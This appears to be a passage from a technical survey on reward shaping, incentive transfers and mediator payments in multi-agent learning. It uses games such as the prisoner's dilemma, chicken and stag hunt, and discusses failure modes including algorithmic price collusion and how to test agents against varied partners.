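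In the prisoner's dilemma, players can keep up to 3/4 of their own reward and have no reason to defect. If each gives the other 1/4, a lone defector keeps 3 of its 4 points and gets nothing from its partner, who scored 0. Its total of 3 is the same as for mutual cooperation. The cooperator gets 1 point from the defector, the same as for mutual defection. Players who keep slightly less than 3/4 therefore always prefer to cooperate. In chicken, they can keep at most 2/3.

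These contracts have no net cost to the players when they cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each hand over 0.75 and receive 0.75. There would be a net transfer between them only if one defected.

The stag hunt shows how much stricter this standard is than the selfishness level. In the language-model experiment, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they differ, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. With these payoffs, each player can keep at most 2/3 of their own reward, because the transfers must make hunting stag worthwhile even when the other player hunts hare. This removes the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. No such contract solves Bach or Stravinsky, because players who choose different concerts earn nothing and so have nothing to transfer.

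Selfish players do not always have a reason to sign the contract. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players get 1 each without the contract and 3 each with it. But in chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway expects to get 4 without the contract, and Willis and colleagues acknowledge that signing would be irrational for that driver.

Unequal payoffs also raise the question of how to divide the gains. Willis and colleagues multiply one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by three, so that mutual cooperation gives 9 and 3. Under the contract that lets both keep as much of their own reward as possible, each gives half of its reward to the other, and both end up with 6. The player with the larger payoffs could reasonably object, but it can't keep more of its own reward, because it would then gain by defecting. One solution is to give the surplus to a third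 party, which shares it only among players who cooperated.

#### More than two players

In larger groups, the contract can require players to give away more of their reward. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma with n players, each cooperator gives up 1 point and creates 3 points, divided equally among the others. The largest share a player can keep is 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players but only 1/4 for ten. Each player still has to weight each other player's reward only 1/3 as much as their own, but with nine others these weights add up to three times the weight on the player's own reward. A designer can set nine weights as easily as one, whereas players who fund them have to give away three quarters of what they earn.

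If all the points from a player's cooperation go to one particular neighbour, the players can keep 3/4 of their own rewards, however large the group is. Each player gives the rest only to the player whose choice affects it, because every other player already receives a share from someone else.

In Apt and Schäfer's version, a cooperator gives the full 3 points to every other player. The selfishness level falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/5 with three and 1/26 with ten, because a defection reduces the group's total by more when there are more players. Whether cooperation is harder to support with added rewards in a large group therefore depends on whether the players split a fixed benefit or each receive it in full.

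### Promises that nobody collects

An outsider who can't change the rules or fine anyone can still promise to pay players for certain outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study how much this costs in *K-Implementation*. They assume that players believe the promises, that the outsider can see what everyone does, and that no player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. An outcome has a k-implementation if the outsider can make it the only one left after dominated strategies are ruled out, while paying at most k.

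An outsider who wants players to reach a target outcome must pay the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating from the target while the others stick to it. This price is zero exactly when the target is already an equilibrium. Even then, the outsider has to promise money to get players to the target, but only for outcomes that won't occur.

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two users and two service providers, one fast and one slow. A user gets 6 from using the fast provider alone and 4 from using the slow one alone. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. An outsider promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user's best choice is now the fast provider whatever the second does, and the second user's best choice is the slow provider whatever the first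 does. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

The same method works in Bach or Stravinsky. The outsider promises row 2 points for being at Bach alone and column 3 points for the same. Neither friend can then do better at Stravinsky, so both go to Bach and neither collects the promised points. Sending them to Stravinsky would cost just as little, so the outsider has no cost reason to favour one friend over the other.

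In chicken, an outsider can choose who swerves by promising one driver slightly more than 1 point if they crash and the other slightly more than 1 point if both swerve. The first driver then always goes straight and the second always swerves, so the outsider never has to give either reward. To keep both drivers swerving, the outsider must give each of them 1 point every round, because each would gain that much by going straight. Sustaining mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also takes a total of 2 points a round.

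| Target | Selfishness level | Smallest social weight | Share each player hands over | Outsider's cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (prisoner's dilemma) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Both swerve (chicken) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Both go to Bach | 0 | 0 | No share works | 0 |

At these limits, a player is indifferent in at least one case, so a learner needs slightly more. The outsider gives out 2 points in each of the first two games. This raises the players' total from 2 to 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only from 5 to 6 in chicken if one driver would otherwise have yielded. In that case, the outsider gives out more than the players gain.

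If the added rewards were real money, paying each player a multiple of the total reward would be wasteful. At λ = 1/2, two cooperators would each receive half of 6, or 3 points, although 1 point is enough to stop them defecting. The other 2 points are wasted because a lone defector would receive 2 points as well. An outsider who could impose fines would do better still. A fine of slightly more than 1 for going straight against a swerver would keep both drivers swerving, so neither would ever pay it.

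### What learners cost to steer

Learners collect some promised rewards that perfectly rational players would never collect, because they don't know at first which action is best and they keep exploring. Suppose two ε-greedy learners have settled on Bach with ε = 0.1, and the promises of 2 and 3 still stand. Each learner goes to Stravinsky by chance in 5% of rounds, which usually leaves the other alone at Bach. The outsider then pays about 0.24 points a round on average, or 9,500 over 40,000 rounds. Withdrawing the promises would save all of this, but the outsider would have to be confident that the learners will stay at Bach.

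Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study the cost for any learning rule with vanishing regret. Under such a rule, a learner's average reward over a long run comes to be at least as high as the best single action in hindsight would have earned. A mediator who knows the game watches every round and may pay the players but not fine them.

No fixed total budget is enough for all such learners. The proof uses a game with two equilibria, where the mediator wants the players to leave the bad one. The players stay there unless an offer makes it worthwhile for one of them to leave. They then choose moves that collect more than half a point from the mediator, and return to the bad equilibrium when the offers stop. The budget covers only a limited number of these departures, so the regret they cause stays small. Once the budget runs out, the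 players stay at the bad equilibrium for the rest of the game.

This is consistent with the example in which a free promise brought two belief learners to Bach for good, because those learners stay at an equilibrium once they reach it. Vanishing regret alone doesn't guarantee that, so to rely on a temporary signal, a designer needs to know how the agents learn, not just that they learn reasonably well.

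The total payment may have to grow without limit, but the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a mediator pays each player in two parts. A player who takes its target action gets a small bonus, plus an extra point if any other player has failed to take theirs. The extra point makes the target action at least as good as any other, and the small bonus makes it strictly better. As the players learn, they deviate less, so the mediator pays the extra point less often. The mediator sets a smaller bonus for a longer run, because a weak incentive has more time to work.

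If learners' regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the average payment per round shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of that number grows. Suppose two players each have a total regret of at most √T after T rounds. After a million rounds, the average payment is guaranteed to be at most 0.18 per player per round. Running sixteen times as long halves this limit but raises the limit on the total payment eightfold. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to make these limits tight, and actual payments may be much lower.

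This guarantee doesn't cover Q-learners that never reduce their exploration. With ε fixed at 0.1, they lose roughly the same amount to random moves in every round, so neither their average regret nor the 0.24 points a round in the example above falls to zero.

Zhang and colleagues show that a mediator using payments alone may be unable to hold players at a mixed equilibrium. If it can also recommend actions, it only has to get players to follow its advice, and it can steer them to a much wider range of outcomes, including the coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky.

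Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves that players make. It may need to reward a player for being willing to hunt a stag while others forage, but it rarely sees that situation in play. If it instead pays for hunting whatever the others do, it keeps paying once everyone hunts. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the payment per round works in all such games. If the limit can grow with the length of the run, steering is possible, but the average payment falls so slowly that halving its guaranteed upper bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

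### Agents that learn to pay each other

An agent can also learn how much reward to give the others. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called Escape Room. In its two-player version, one agent can leave through a door and get 10 points, but only if the other pulls a lever, and an agent loses 1 point for moving. Neither wants to pull the lever. If the agent at the door gave the other 2 points for pulling it, both would gain.

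Adding "give a reward" to an agent's list of actions doesn't work well. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately but changes the other agent's behavior only after many learning updates, usually spread over several episodes, so the giver may never learn that its gifts worked.

Yang and colleagues give each agent a separate incentive function, a neural network that looks at what the others do and decides how much to reward each of them. Their method, called LIO, repeats these steps:

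1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the environment plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its behaviour to increase that sum.
3. The agents play another episode with their new behaviour.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental reward in the second episode, minus a cost for the rewards it gave in the first.

In the last step, the agent calculates how a slightly larger gift would have changed the other agent's update, and how that change would have affected its own reward. To do this, it must know how the other agent learns or build a model of that learning from observation. Because LIO uses gifts to influence the other agent, the agent doesn't have to choose its moves for that purpose, as it would in opponent shaping through moves.

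In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can benefit from giving up some of its own reward to get its partner to cooperate. A partner that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point and raises the agent's score by 3, so a gift of slightly more than 1 point leaves both better off. If both agents offer this gift, both cooperate and the gifts cancel out. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a memoryless version of the repeated game if they follow exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. In that version the gifts have to continue, because without them each agent would still gain a point by defecting.

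LIO also consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room and came close to an ideal division of labour in Cleanup, the game with the polluted river. However, the agents don't give up the full value of their gifts. The penalty for giving affects only what the incentive function learns, and nothing is deducted from the reward that trains the giver's behaviour. Part of what recipients receive is therefore added reward rather than a transfer from the giver, which isn't the case under Willis and colleagues' contracts.

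In a 2018 design by Baumann and colleagues, a planner outside the game learns what rewards to give to raise the players' total. Because the planner has no favourite of its own and doesn't have to profit from the gifts, it can fund outcomes that no single player would. If the rewards are real, somebody else has to provide its budget. The planner also has the same limits as any other outsider. It can stop the rewards once the friends have settled on Bach and they will keep choosing it, but players of a single-round prisoner's dilemma won't keep cooperating after the rewards end.

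### When the rewards change

An incentive of the right size can become too small if the game's own rewards grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) analyses MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a token must be worth at least 1 point to make cooperation the best choice. If all the payoffs become five times as large, that minimum rises to 5.

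The DRIVE method calculates the incentive from the rewards themselves. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and that reward. The agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, the agent uses the lowest reply.

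Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator and reports its reward of 4. The cooperator has averaged 0, so it replies −4. The defector's shaped reward is then 0 and the cooperator's is 4. With these two payoffs swapped, an agent facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and an agent facing a defector earns 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is always better. Multiplying all the payoffs by five multiplies the incentive by five.

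The calculation assumes that the exploitation has gone on for some time. If only the defector reports, its shaped reward is its partner's average. After a long spell of mutual cooperation that average is almost 3, so a single defection earns almost as much as cooperation would have. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the method would respond to persistent exploitation and not to chance, but this choice also makes the penalty for an occasional defection close to zero.

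DRIVE doesn't solve Bach or Stravinsky either. If the friends always meet at Bach and both report their rewards, the row player's shaped reward becomes 1 and the column player's becomes 4. Each now prefers the other's favourite concert, and they still have to agree on one.

Altmann and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game, and a twelve-agent version of Harvest. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the coin games and Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training. In one condition, the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. The remaining conditions used sudden jumps and repeated swings.

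Agents using DRIVE cooperated about as much as before, except for brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. Agents using MATE kept their level of cooperation only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and in some cases did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO still worked in the four-agent coin game but got worse elsewhere. Although it learns its incentives, they are tied to the old reward scale and take time to adjust.

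Inequity aversion did badly even with constant rewards, partly because of its settings. The penalty for being ahead was 0.05 per point, the value that had worked best in Cleanup and Harvest. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is 3 points ahead, so it gains 1 point by defecting and loses only 0.15 to the penalty.

DRIVE also depends on honest replies. A neighbour that understates its average lowers the other agent's shaped reward and raises its own by the same amount. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. A company that trains all the agents can enforce the protocol, but separate owners would have a reason to cheat if they valued the exchanged rewards.

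### Training in altered games

A designer who controls all the agents can avoid paying anyone by changing the rewards only during training. Reward randomisation (Tang et al., 2021) trains agents in versions of a game with altered rewards, then returns them to the original game.

The stag hunt in which a lone hunter gets −2 and a forager gets 1 shows why this can work. Belief learners seldom both hunt from the outset in this game. Suppose the designer draws a new payoff for the lone hunter uniformly at random between −2 and 2. A quarter of the draws will be above 1, which makes hunting the better choice whatever the other player does. With ten draws, there is a 94% chance that at least one pair will learn to hunt for this reason alone.

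When that pair returns to the original game, each player is almost certain that the other will hunt. Both keep hunting, because that belief only has to be above 3/4. The designer can find such pairs by comparing how much each pair earns in the original game. Unlike the designers of the potentials in Boutilier's game, the designer here doesn't have to know in advance which behaviour to encourage.

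The method can only find equilibria that the original game already has, so it can't keep players cooperating in a single-round prisoner's dilemma or keep both drivers swerving in chicken.

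## How careless shaping fails, and how to check for it

In each of the games covered so far, a badly chosen shaping reward can make someone worse off. The table lists some examples.

| Signal | Game | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for riding toward the goal, no penalty for riding away | Bicycle (one agent) | The agent rides in circles |
| Bonuses for mismatching that aren't potential-based | Boutilier's coordination game | The agents learn to miscoordinate |
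| Large bonus for every act of cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma with a plain learner | The partner learns to exploit the agent |
| Large bonus for copying the partner's last move | Prisoner's dilemma with a constant cooperator | The agent settles for 3 points when it could get 4 |
| Relative reward | Chicken | Both drivers always crash |
| Bonus for switching concerts every round | Bach or Stravinsky | Friends who start apart never meet |
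| Potentials that favour alliances | Lemonade Stand Game | Two sellers ally and the third loses |

Most of these failures are easy to spot because an agent's real reward is low in the game it trained on. Others are harder to notice because they may affect only a game's worst equilibrium, appear only when the agent meets new partners, or harm people whose rewards nobody is measuring.

### Altruism that protects a bad equilibrium

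A social weight can make a bad equilibrium more stable, because a player who leaves it may hurt those who stay. Suppose two flatmates each pay 2 for a shared internet contract that costs 4, although another contract costing 1 would serve them both just as well. A selfish flatmate would switch alone and pay 1, leaving the other to pay 4. A flatmate with a social weight of w = 1/2 also counts half of the other's costs. Staying then costs 2 + 1 = 3 and switching costs 1 + 2 = 3, so they have no reason to switch. With w = 1, a flatmate would stay however expensive the contract was, because switching alone adds 1 to the pair's total cost.

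Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) use a general version of this example in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Two selfish flatmates would stay with a contract that costs up to 2, so their price of anarchy is 2. With w = 1/2, it is 4. For n players who share costs this way, it is n/(1 − w), which grows without limit as w approaches 1.

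The effect is smaller in congestion games, where drivers choose routes and each road gets slower as more of them use it. If delays grow linearly with traffic and all drivers have the same social weight w, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4w)/(2 + w). It rises from 5/2 for selfish drivers to 3 for fully altruistic ones. Caragiannis and colleagues had derived this formula, and Chen and colleagues found a simple network that reaches it exactly.

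The network has three drivers, three main roads and three side streets. With w = 1, a main road takes 2 minutes per car on it and a side street takes 1. Each driver's short route uses one main road and one side street, and no two short routes share a road. Each driver's long route uses the other two main roads and a different side street. If all three take their short routes, each trip lasts 3 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries two cars and each trip lasts 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

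If only one driver leaves the long route, that driver gets home in 8 minutes but delays one of the others by a minute. A fully altruistic driver therefore has no reason to switch, and the three can stay at a total of 27 minutes even though a total of 9 is possible. Selfish drivers would never get stuck, because the short route is quicker for each driver whatever the other two do.

The price of anarchy doesn't measure how likely the worst equilibrium is. In this network, an altruistic driver is indifferent about leaving the long route, and once one driver has left, the others reduce the total delay by following. Learners that explore would therefore probably escape the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also show that the best equilibrium improves with altruism. In linear congestion games, its total delay is at most 2/(1 + w) times the minimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as w rises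 from 0 to 1. So altruism can help if the designer is able to start the agents near the good equilibrium, but it can do harm if the designer leaves the starting point to chance.

Altruism also improves the worst pure equilibrium in some games. If every driver chooses a single road from the same list, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 4/(3 + w), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. In a class of games that includes choosing where to build facilities, the price of anarchy is 2 regardless of the weights.

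A designer can check whether a player helps or harms the others by being the only one to leave the bad equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual defection gives the partner 3 extra points, so a social weight encourages leaving. In the flatmates' case, leaving lowers the other flatmate's payoff by 2, so the same weight discourages it.

Unequal weights make the guarantee weaker. If some drivers are selfish and others fully altruistic, Chen and colleagues' formula for congestion games guarantees only that total travel time is at most 7 times the minimum, though the true limit may be lower.

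### Rewards that work only with the right partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired Q-learners that had different moral rewards. The utilitarian and norm-following agents had rewards like those Tennant later gave language models. A norm-following agent lost 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, and a kind agent gained 5 points whenever it cooperated. An equality agent got a larger reward the closer the two payoffs were, and a fifth type combined kindness and equality.

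In the prisoner's dilemma, the four agent types other than the equality agent cooperated with each other in every run, but a selfish learner exploited all four in all 100 runs. A designer who had tested each of them only against copies of itself would have seen perfect cooperation and missed the exploitation.

The norm-following agent is the most surprising of the four because it has no incentive to defend itself against a defector, even though its rule allows it to defect in return. The rule never rewards defecting, and once the partner has defected, both of the agent's moves earn 0. The equality agent did defect against the selfish learner, since equal payoffs meet its goal whether they are high or low. For the same reason, it ended in mutual defection with a copy of itself in half of the runs, though in longer runs it slowly learned to cooperate.

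How often the selfish learner defected against cooperators also depended on the game. In a version of chicken, it exploited the four cooperative types in 56 to 57% of runs. In a stag hunt, it defected against cooperators in at most 43% of runs, and defecting lowered its own payoff by a point.

Larger groups failed in a way that these pairs couldn't. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 learning agents in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. The agents came in nine types, including antisocial ones such as an agent that gained 5 points for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner, and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section.

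When norm-followers were in the majority, they soon cooperated almost all the time, but only about 60% of all moves were cooperative. Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70%. The norm-followers had learned to pick partners that defected. They lose points only for defecting against a cooperator, so they can't break their rule with a known defector.

Even a well-trained norm-follower might do this because it still explores. With ε = 0.05, it defects by accident in 2.5% of rounds. It loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points of moral reward a round with a cooperative partner, and nothing with a defector. The 3 points the game gives for mutual cooperation don't offset this loss, because the moral reward completely replaces the game's reward.

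The norm-followers received high moral rewards, especially when they were in the majority, but the lowest real rewards of any type. The antisocial agents they chose as partners did particularly well. In earlier work on purely selfish populations, partner choice had encouraged cooperation because selfish agents prefer cooperators, but here it benefited defectors.

A selfish agent's behaviour also depended on which agents were in the majority. Among eight utilitarians, it cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training. Among eight equality agents, it cooperated nearly 40% of the time and for longer, probably because those agents cooperated about as often themselves. The equality reward, which had looked worst in pairs, therefore led a selfish agent to cooperate most.

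### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Shaping that helps two players cooperate can also help two firms keep their prices high. Suppose two sellers with no costs each charge either 5 or 3. Two customers each want one item, will pay up to 6, and buy from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller gets one customer.

The sellers earn 5 each if both charge the high price and 3 each if both charge the low price. If only one seller charges the low price, it gets both customers and earns 6, while the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. Moving from low prices to high ones raises the sellers' total from 6 to 10 and lowers the customers' total gain from 6 to 2.

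The methods that bring about cooperation also work here. Pavlov is stable in this game whenever γ is above 1/2, as it was in the game Babes and colleagues used. With γ = 0.9, their method would give potentials of 50 after matching prices and 48 after different ones, which would favour high prices early in learning. A designer who looked only at the sellers' real rewards would consider this a success.

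Learners may collude even without shaping. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated Q-learners that set prices repeatedly and couldn't communicate. The learners settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

Pavlov works in a similar way. Bertrand and colleagues call it collusion when their Q-learners learn it, although the same behaviour looks like a good result in a prisoner's dilemma with no third party. More recent work on pricing often measures firms' gains and losses. For example, the early price cuts that hurt both firms in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* would have helped their customers.

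These results show that raising the players' total is a poor goal when the players' gains come from somebody else. If the sellers' shaping rewards gave the customers' gains the same weight as their own, the sellers would have no reason to raise prices, because everyone's gains add up to 12 in every case. The results don't show that pricing programs in real markets collude, because Q-learners' cooperation is sensitive to their settings, and real firms also face changing demand and new competitors.

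### Reasonable advice in a larger task

In small games, a designer can work out every equilibrium before choosing a signal, but larger tasks force designers to rely on rules of thumb about good play. In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko tested such rules on KeepAway, a simulated football task in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other. Their three shaping schemes encouraged behaviours such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates or taking on a specific role.

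Shaping could reduce the agents' learning time, but it could also change the group's final performance. Potential-based shaping leaves the task's equilibria unchanged, so a different final performance means the agents had settled on different behaviour or were still learning. A shaping rule that sounds sensible to a football coach therefore needs to be tested against unshaped agents for long enough to compare final performance as well as learning speed.

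A shaping rule can also be right in only some situations. In *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems*, De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues (2016) consider agents that affect each other only in certain places, such as warehouse vehicles near the entrance to a corridor. One common method gives each agent a plan for reaching its own goal and a potential that rises with every step of the plan.

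Suppose the plan has ten steps and the goal is worth 100, so the potential rises by 10 per step. Two vehicles have each completed four steps when they meet at a corridor that only one can enter. With γ = 0.9, entering gives a vehicle a shaping reward of 0.9 × 50 − 40 = 5, and waiting gives it 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4. Each vehicle therefore has a 9-point incentive to enter rather than wait. The incentive cancels out over the whole trip, but early in learning it pushes both vehicles into the conflict they need to learn to avoid.

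De Hauwere and colleagues propose using a different potential wherever agents have to coordinate. Their learning algorithm finds these places itself. For each location, it records the rewards an agent receives from then on, groups them by where the other agent was, and runs a statistical test for differences between the groups. The agent starts to take the other's position into account only where the test finds a difference.

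### Turning a bonus into a potential

One safeguard is to give the agent a bonus during an episode and take it back later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with almost any bonus, including one calculated by a neural network. In the simplest version, the agent receives the bonus at every step except the last, when it loses all the bonuses it has collected, adjusted for discounting.

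For example, suppose an episode has three steps, γ = 0.9, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 on each of the first two. At the start, these bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The deduction on the third step is 2.35, which is also worth 1.9 after discounting by 0.81, so the agent's total doesn't change, whatever it did to earn the bonuses. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on what the agent does later, which rules out some methods that reward an agent for keeping its options open.

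Forbes and colleagues tested this with a single agent that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent received a bonus for visiting places it had rarely visited in that episode. This helped it explore but also encouraged it to delay reaching the goal. The table shows the average episode length at the end of training with the largest bonus. Some versions subtract the average bonus from each one, so that the agent doesn't learn to expect gains early in an episode and a huge loss at the end.

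| Bonus | Steps per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 635 (never learned the task) |
| Ordinary bonus | 62 |
| Deducted at the end | 635 (never learned the task) |
| Deducted at the end, average subtracted | 51 |
| Deducted after 10 steps, average subtracted | 38 |
| Deducted after 1 step, average subtracted | 37.5 |

The same proof covers all four converted bonuses. It guarantees that the best behaviour is still the best after the bonus is added, but not that the agent will find it in the time available. With one bonus the agent learned nothing useful, and with another it ended up taking 13 more steps than necessary.

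Published proofs can also be wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting bonuses in 2015, and it appeared to preserve optimal behaviour. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that it does so only for the first action of an episode.

In a game, conversion keeps agents from circling to collect bonuses or learning to miscoordinate for a bonus. The group may still end up at the wrong equilibrium, as it may with fixed potentials. Conversion also stops a bonus from changing the equilibria, even when that is the bonus's purpose. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the first step is also the last, so the agent would never receive the 2 points for cooperating.

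### Fading the bonus out

Another safeguard is to shrink the bonus to zero during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do in a method called PIES. Once the bonus is gone, the agent learns only from real rewards. Forbes and colleagues point out that a bonus has little time to help if it fades early, but fading it late leaves the agent little time to correct what the bonus distorted.

Fading out the bonus removes any outcome that only the bonus was supporting, such as deliberate miscoordination, but it doesn't move agents out of a poor equilibrium of the real game. If a badly designed bonus has led two hunters to forage, each will keep foraging after the bonus is gone, because hunting alone is worse.

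How fast a bonus fades can matter even when the final equilibrium is certain to change. The two drivers in the previous section crashed six times when their bonus for swerving stopped suddenly. Suppose their beliefs are again 0.99 and 0.9, but the bonus starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01 a round. In the third round, the more confident driver starts to go straight while the other still swerves. The second driver sees this, becomes less confident, and keeps swerving as the bonus disappears. They never crash, although one of them still stops swerving.

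### Scoring on real rewards

Designers should leave shaping rewards out of the final score, but published averages sometimes include them. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, that bonus made up about half of the shaper's published average score.

Checking agents' real rewards reveals which ones collect bonuses without doing the task. It also reveals the poor results of norm-followers that chose to play with defectors while earning high moral rewards. But adding the agents' rewards together can hide exploitation. In chicken, a prosocial agent and the plain learner that exploits it earn the same total as two plain learners.

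For this reason, Tennant and colleagues reported the lower of the two payoffs and how equal they were, as well as the total. Equality is misleading by itself because two agents that both defect get equal payoffs. None of these scores measures harm to customers or other outsiders, so detecting it requires a separate record of what happens to them.

### A panel of test partners

The real reward an agent earns also depends on its partner, so a designer should test the agent with several. Four partners are easy to build: a copy of the agent, a plain learner, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Babes and colleagues used two of these. Tennant and colleagues tested their moral learners with the last two, as well as with tit for tat and a random player.

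The table shows an agent's real reward per round with each partner, first in the prisoner's dilemma and then in chicken, where swerving counts as cooperating. It assumes that the agents have no memory and have finished learning, and that when two plain learners play chicken, each is equally likely to be the one that swerves. The numbers are calculated from the payoff tables in the first section.

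| Agent's reward | Copy | Plain learner | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 1 / 2.5 | 1 / 2.5 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
| Bonus of 2 for cooperating | 3 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| Bonus of 2 if both cooperate | 1 or 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Relative reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 0 |

The agent with a bonus for cooperating does very well with its copy, and its weakness shows only against a plain learner or a constant defector, which can exploit it. By contrast, the spiteful agent, which is trained on relative reward, gets the best possible result from a plain learner in chicken and crashes only against its copy or a driver who never swerves. Testing against a constant cooperator shows whether an agent can take advantage of a partner that doesn't react. Babes and colleagues wanted this ability, but another designer might not.

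The choice of game matters as much as the choice of partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the spiteful agent has the same four scores as an agent with no shaping. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* paired several language models with fixed cooperators, fixed defectors and each other. The moral scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied little in a public goods game and more in the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern.

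Testing an agent against a copy of itself can make coordination look easier than it is, because two agents from the same training run have learned the same convention. Stastny and colleagues' separately trained agents often went to different concerts. The panel should therefore include a copy from a separate run. Each pairing also needs many starting points, because a few runs might miss a bad equilibrium with a small basin of attraction. A shaped learner that is supposed to lead should be tested against plain learners with several learning rates, because a slow plain learner can turn the leader into a follower.

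Even a thorough test in pairs would have missed the norm-followers' preference for defectors, which appeared only when agents could choose among many partners. Populations can also differ from pairs in how they learn. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) compares two simulated populations of selfish learners whose long-run outcome wasn't settled at the start. The population whose agents all learned at the same rate was headed for constant defection by step 1,900, while the one with varied learning rates moved toward tit for tat. A designer who expects an agent to join a large group has to test it in a large group with a realistic mix of rewards and learning rates.
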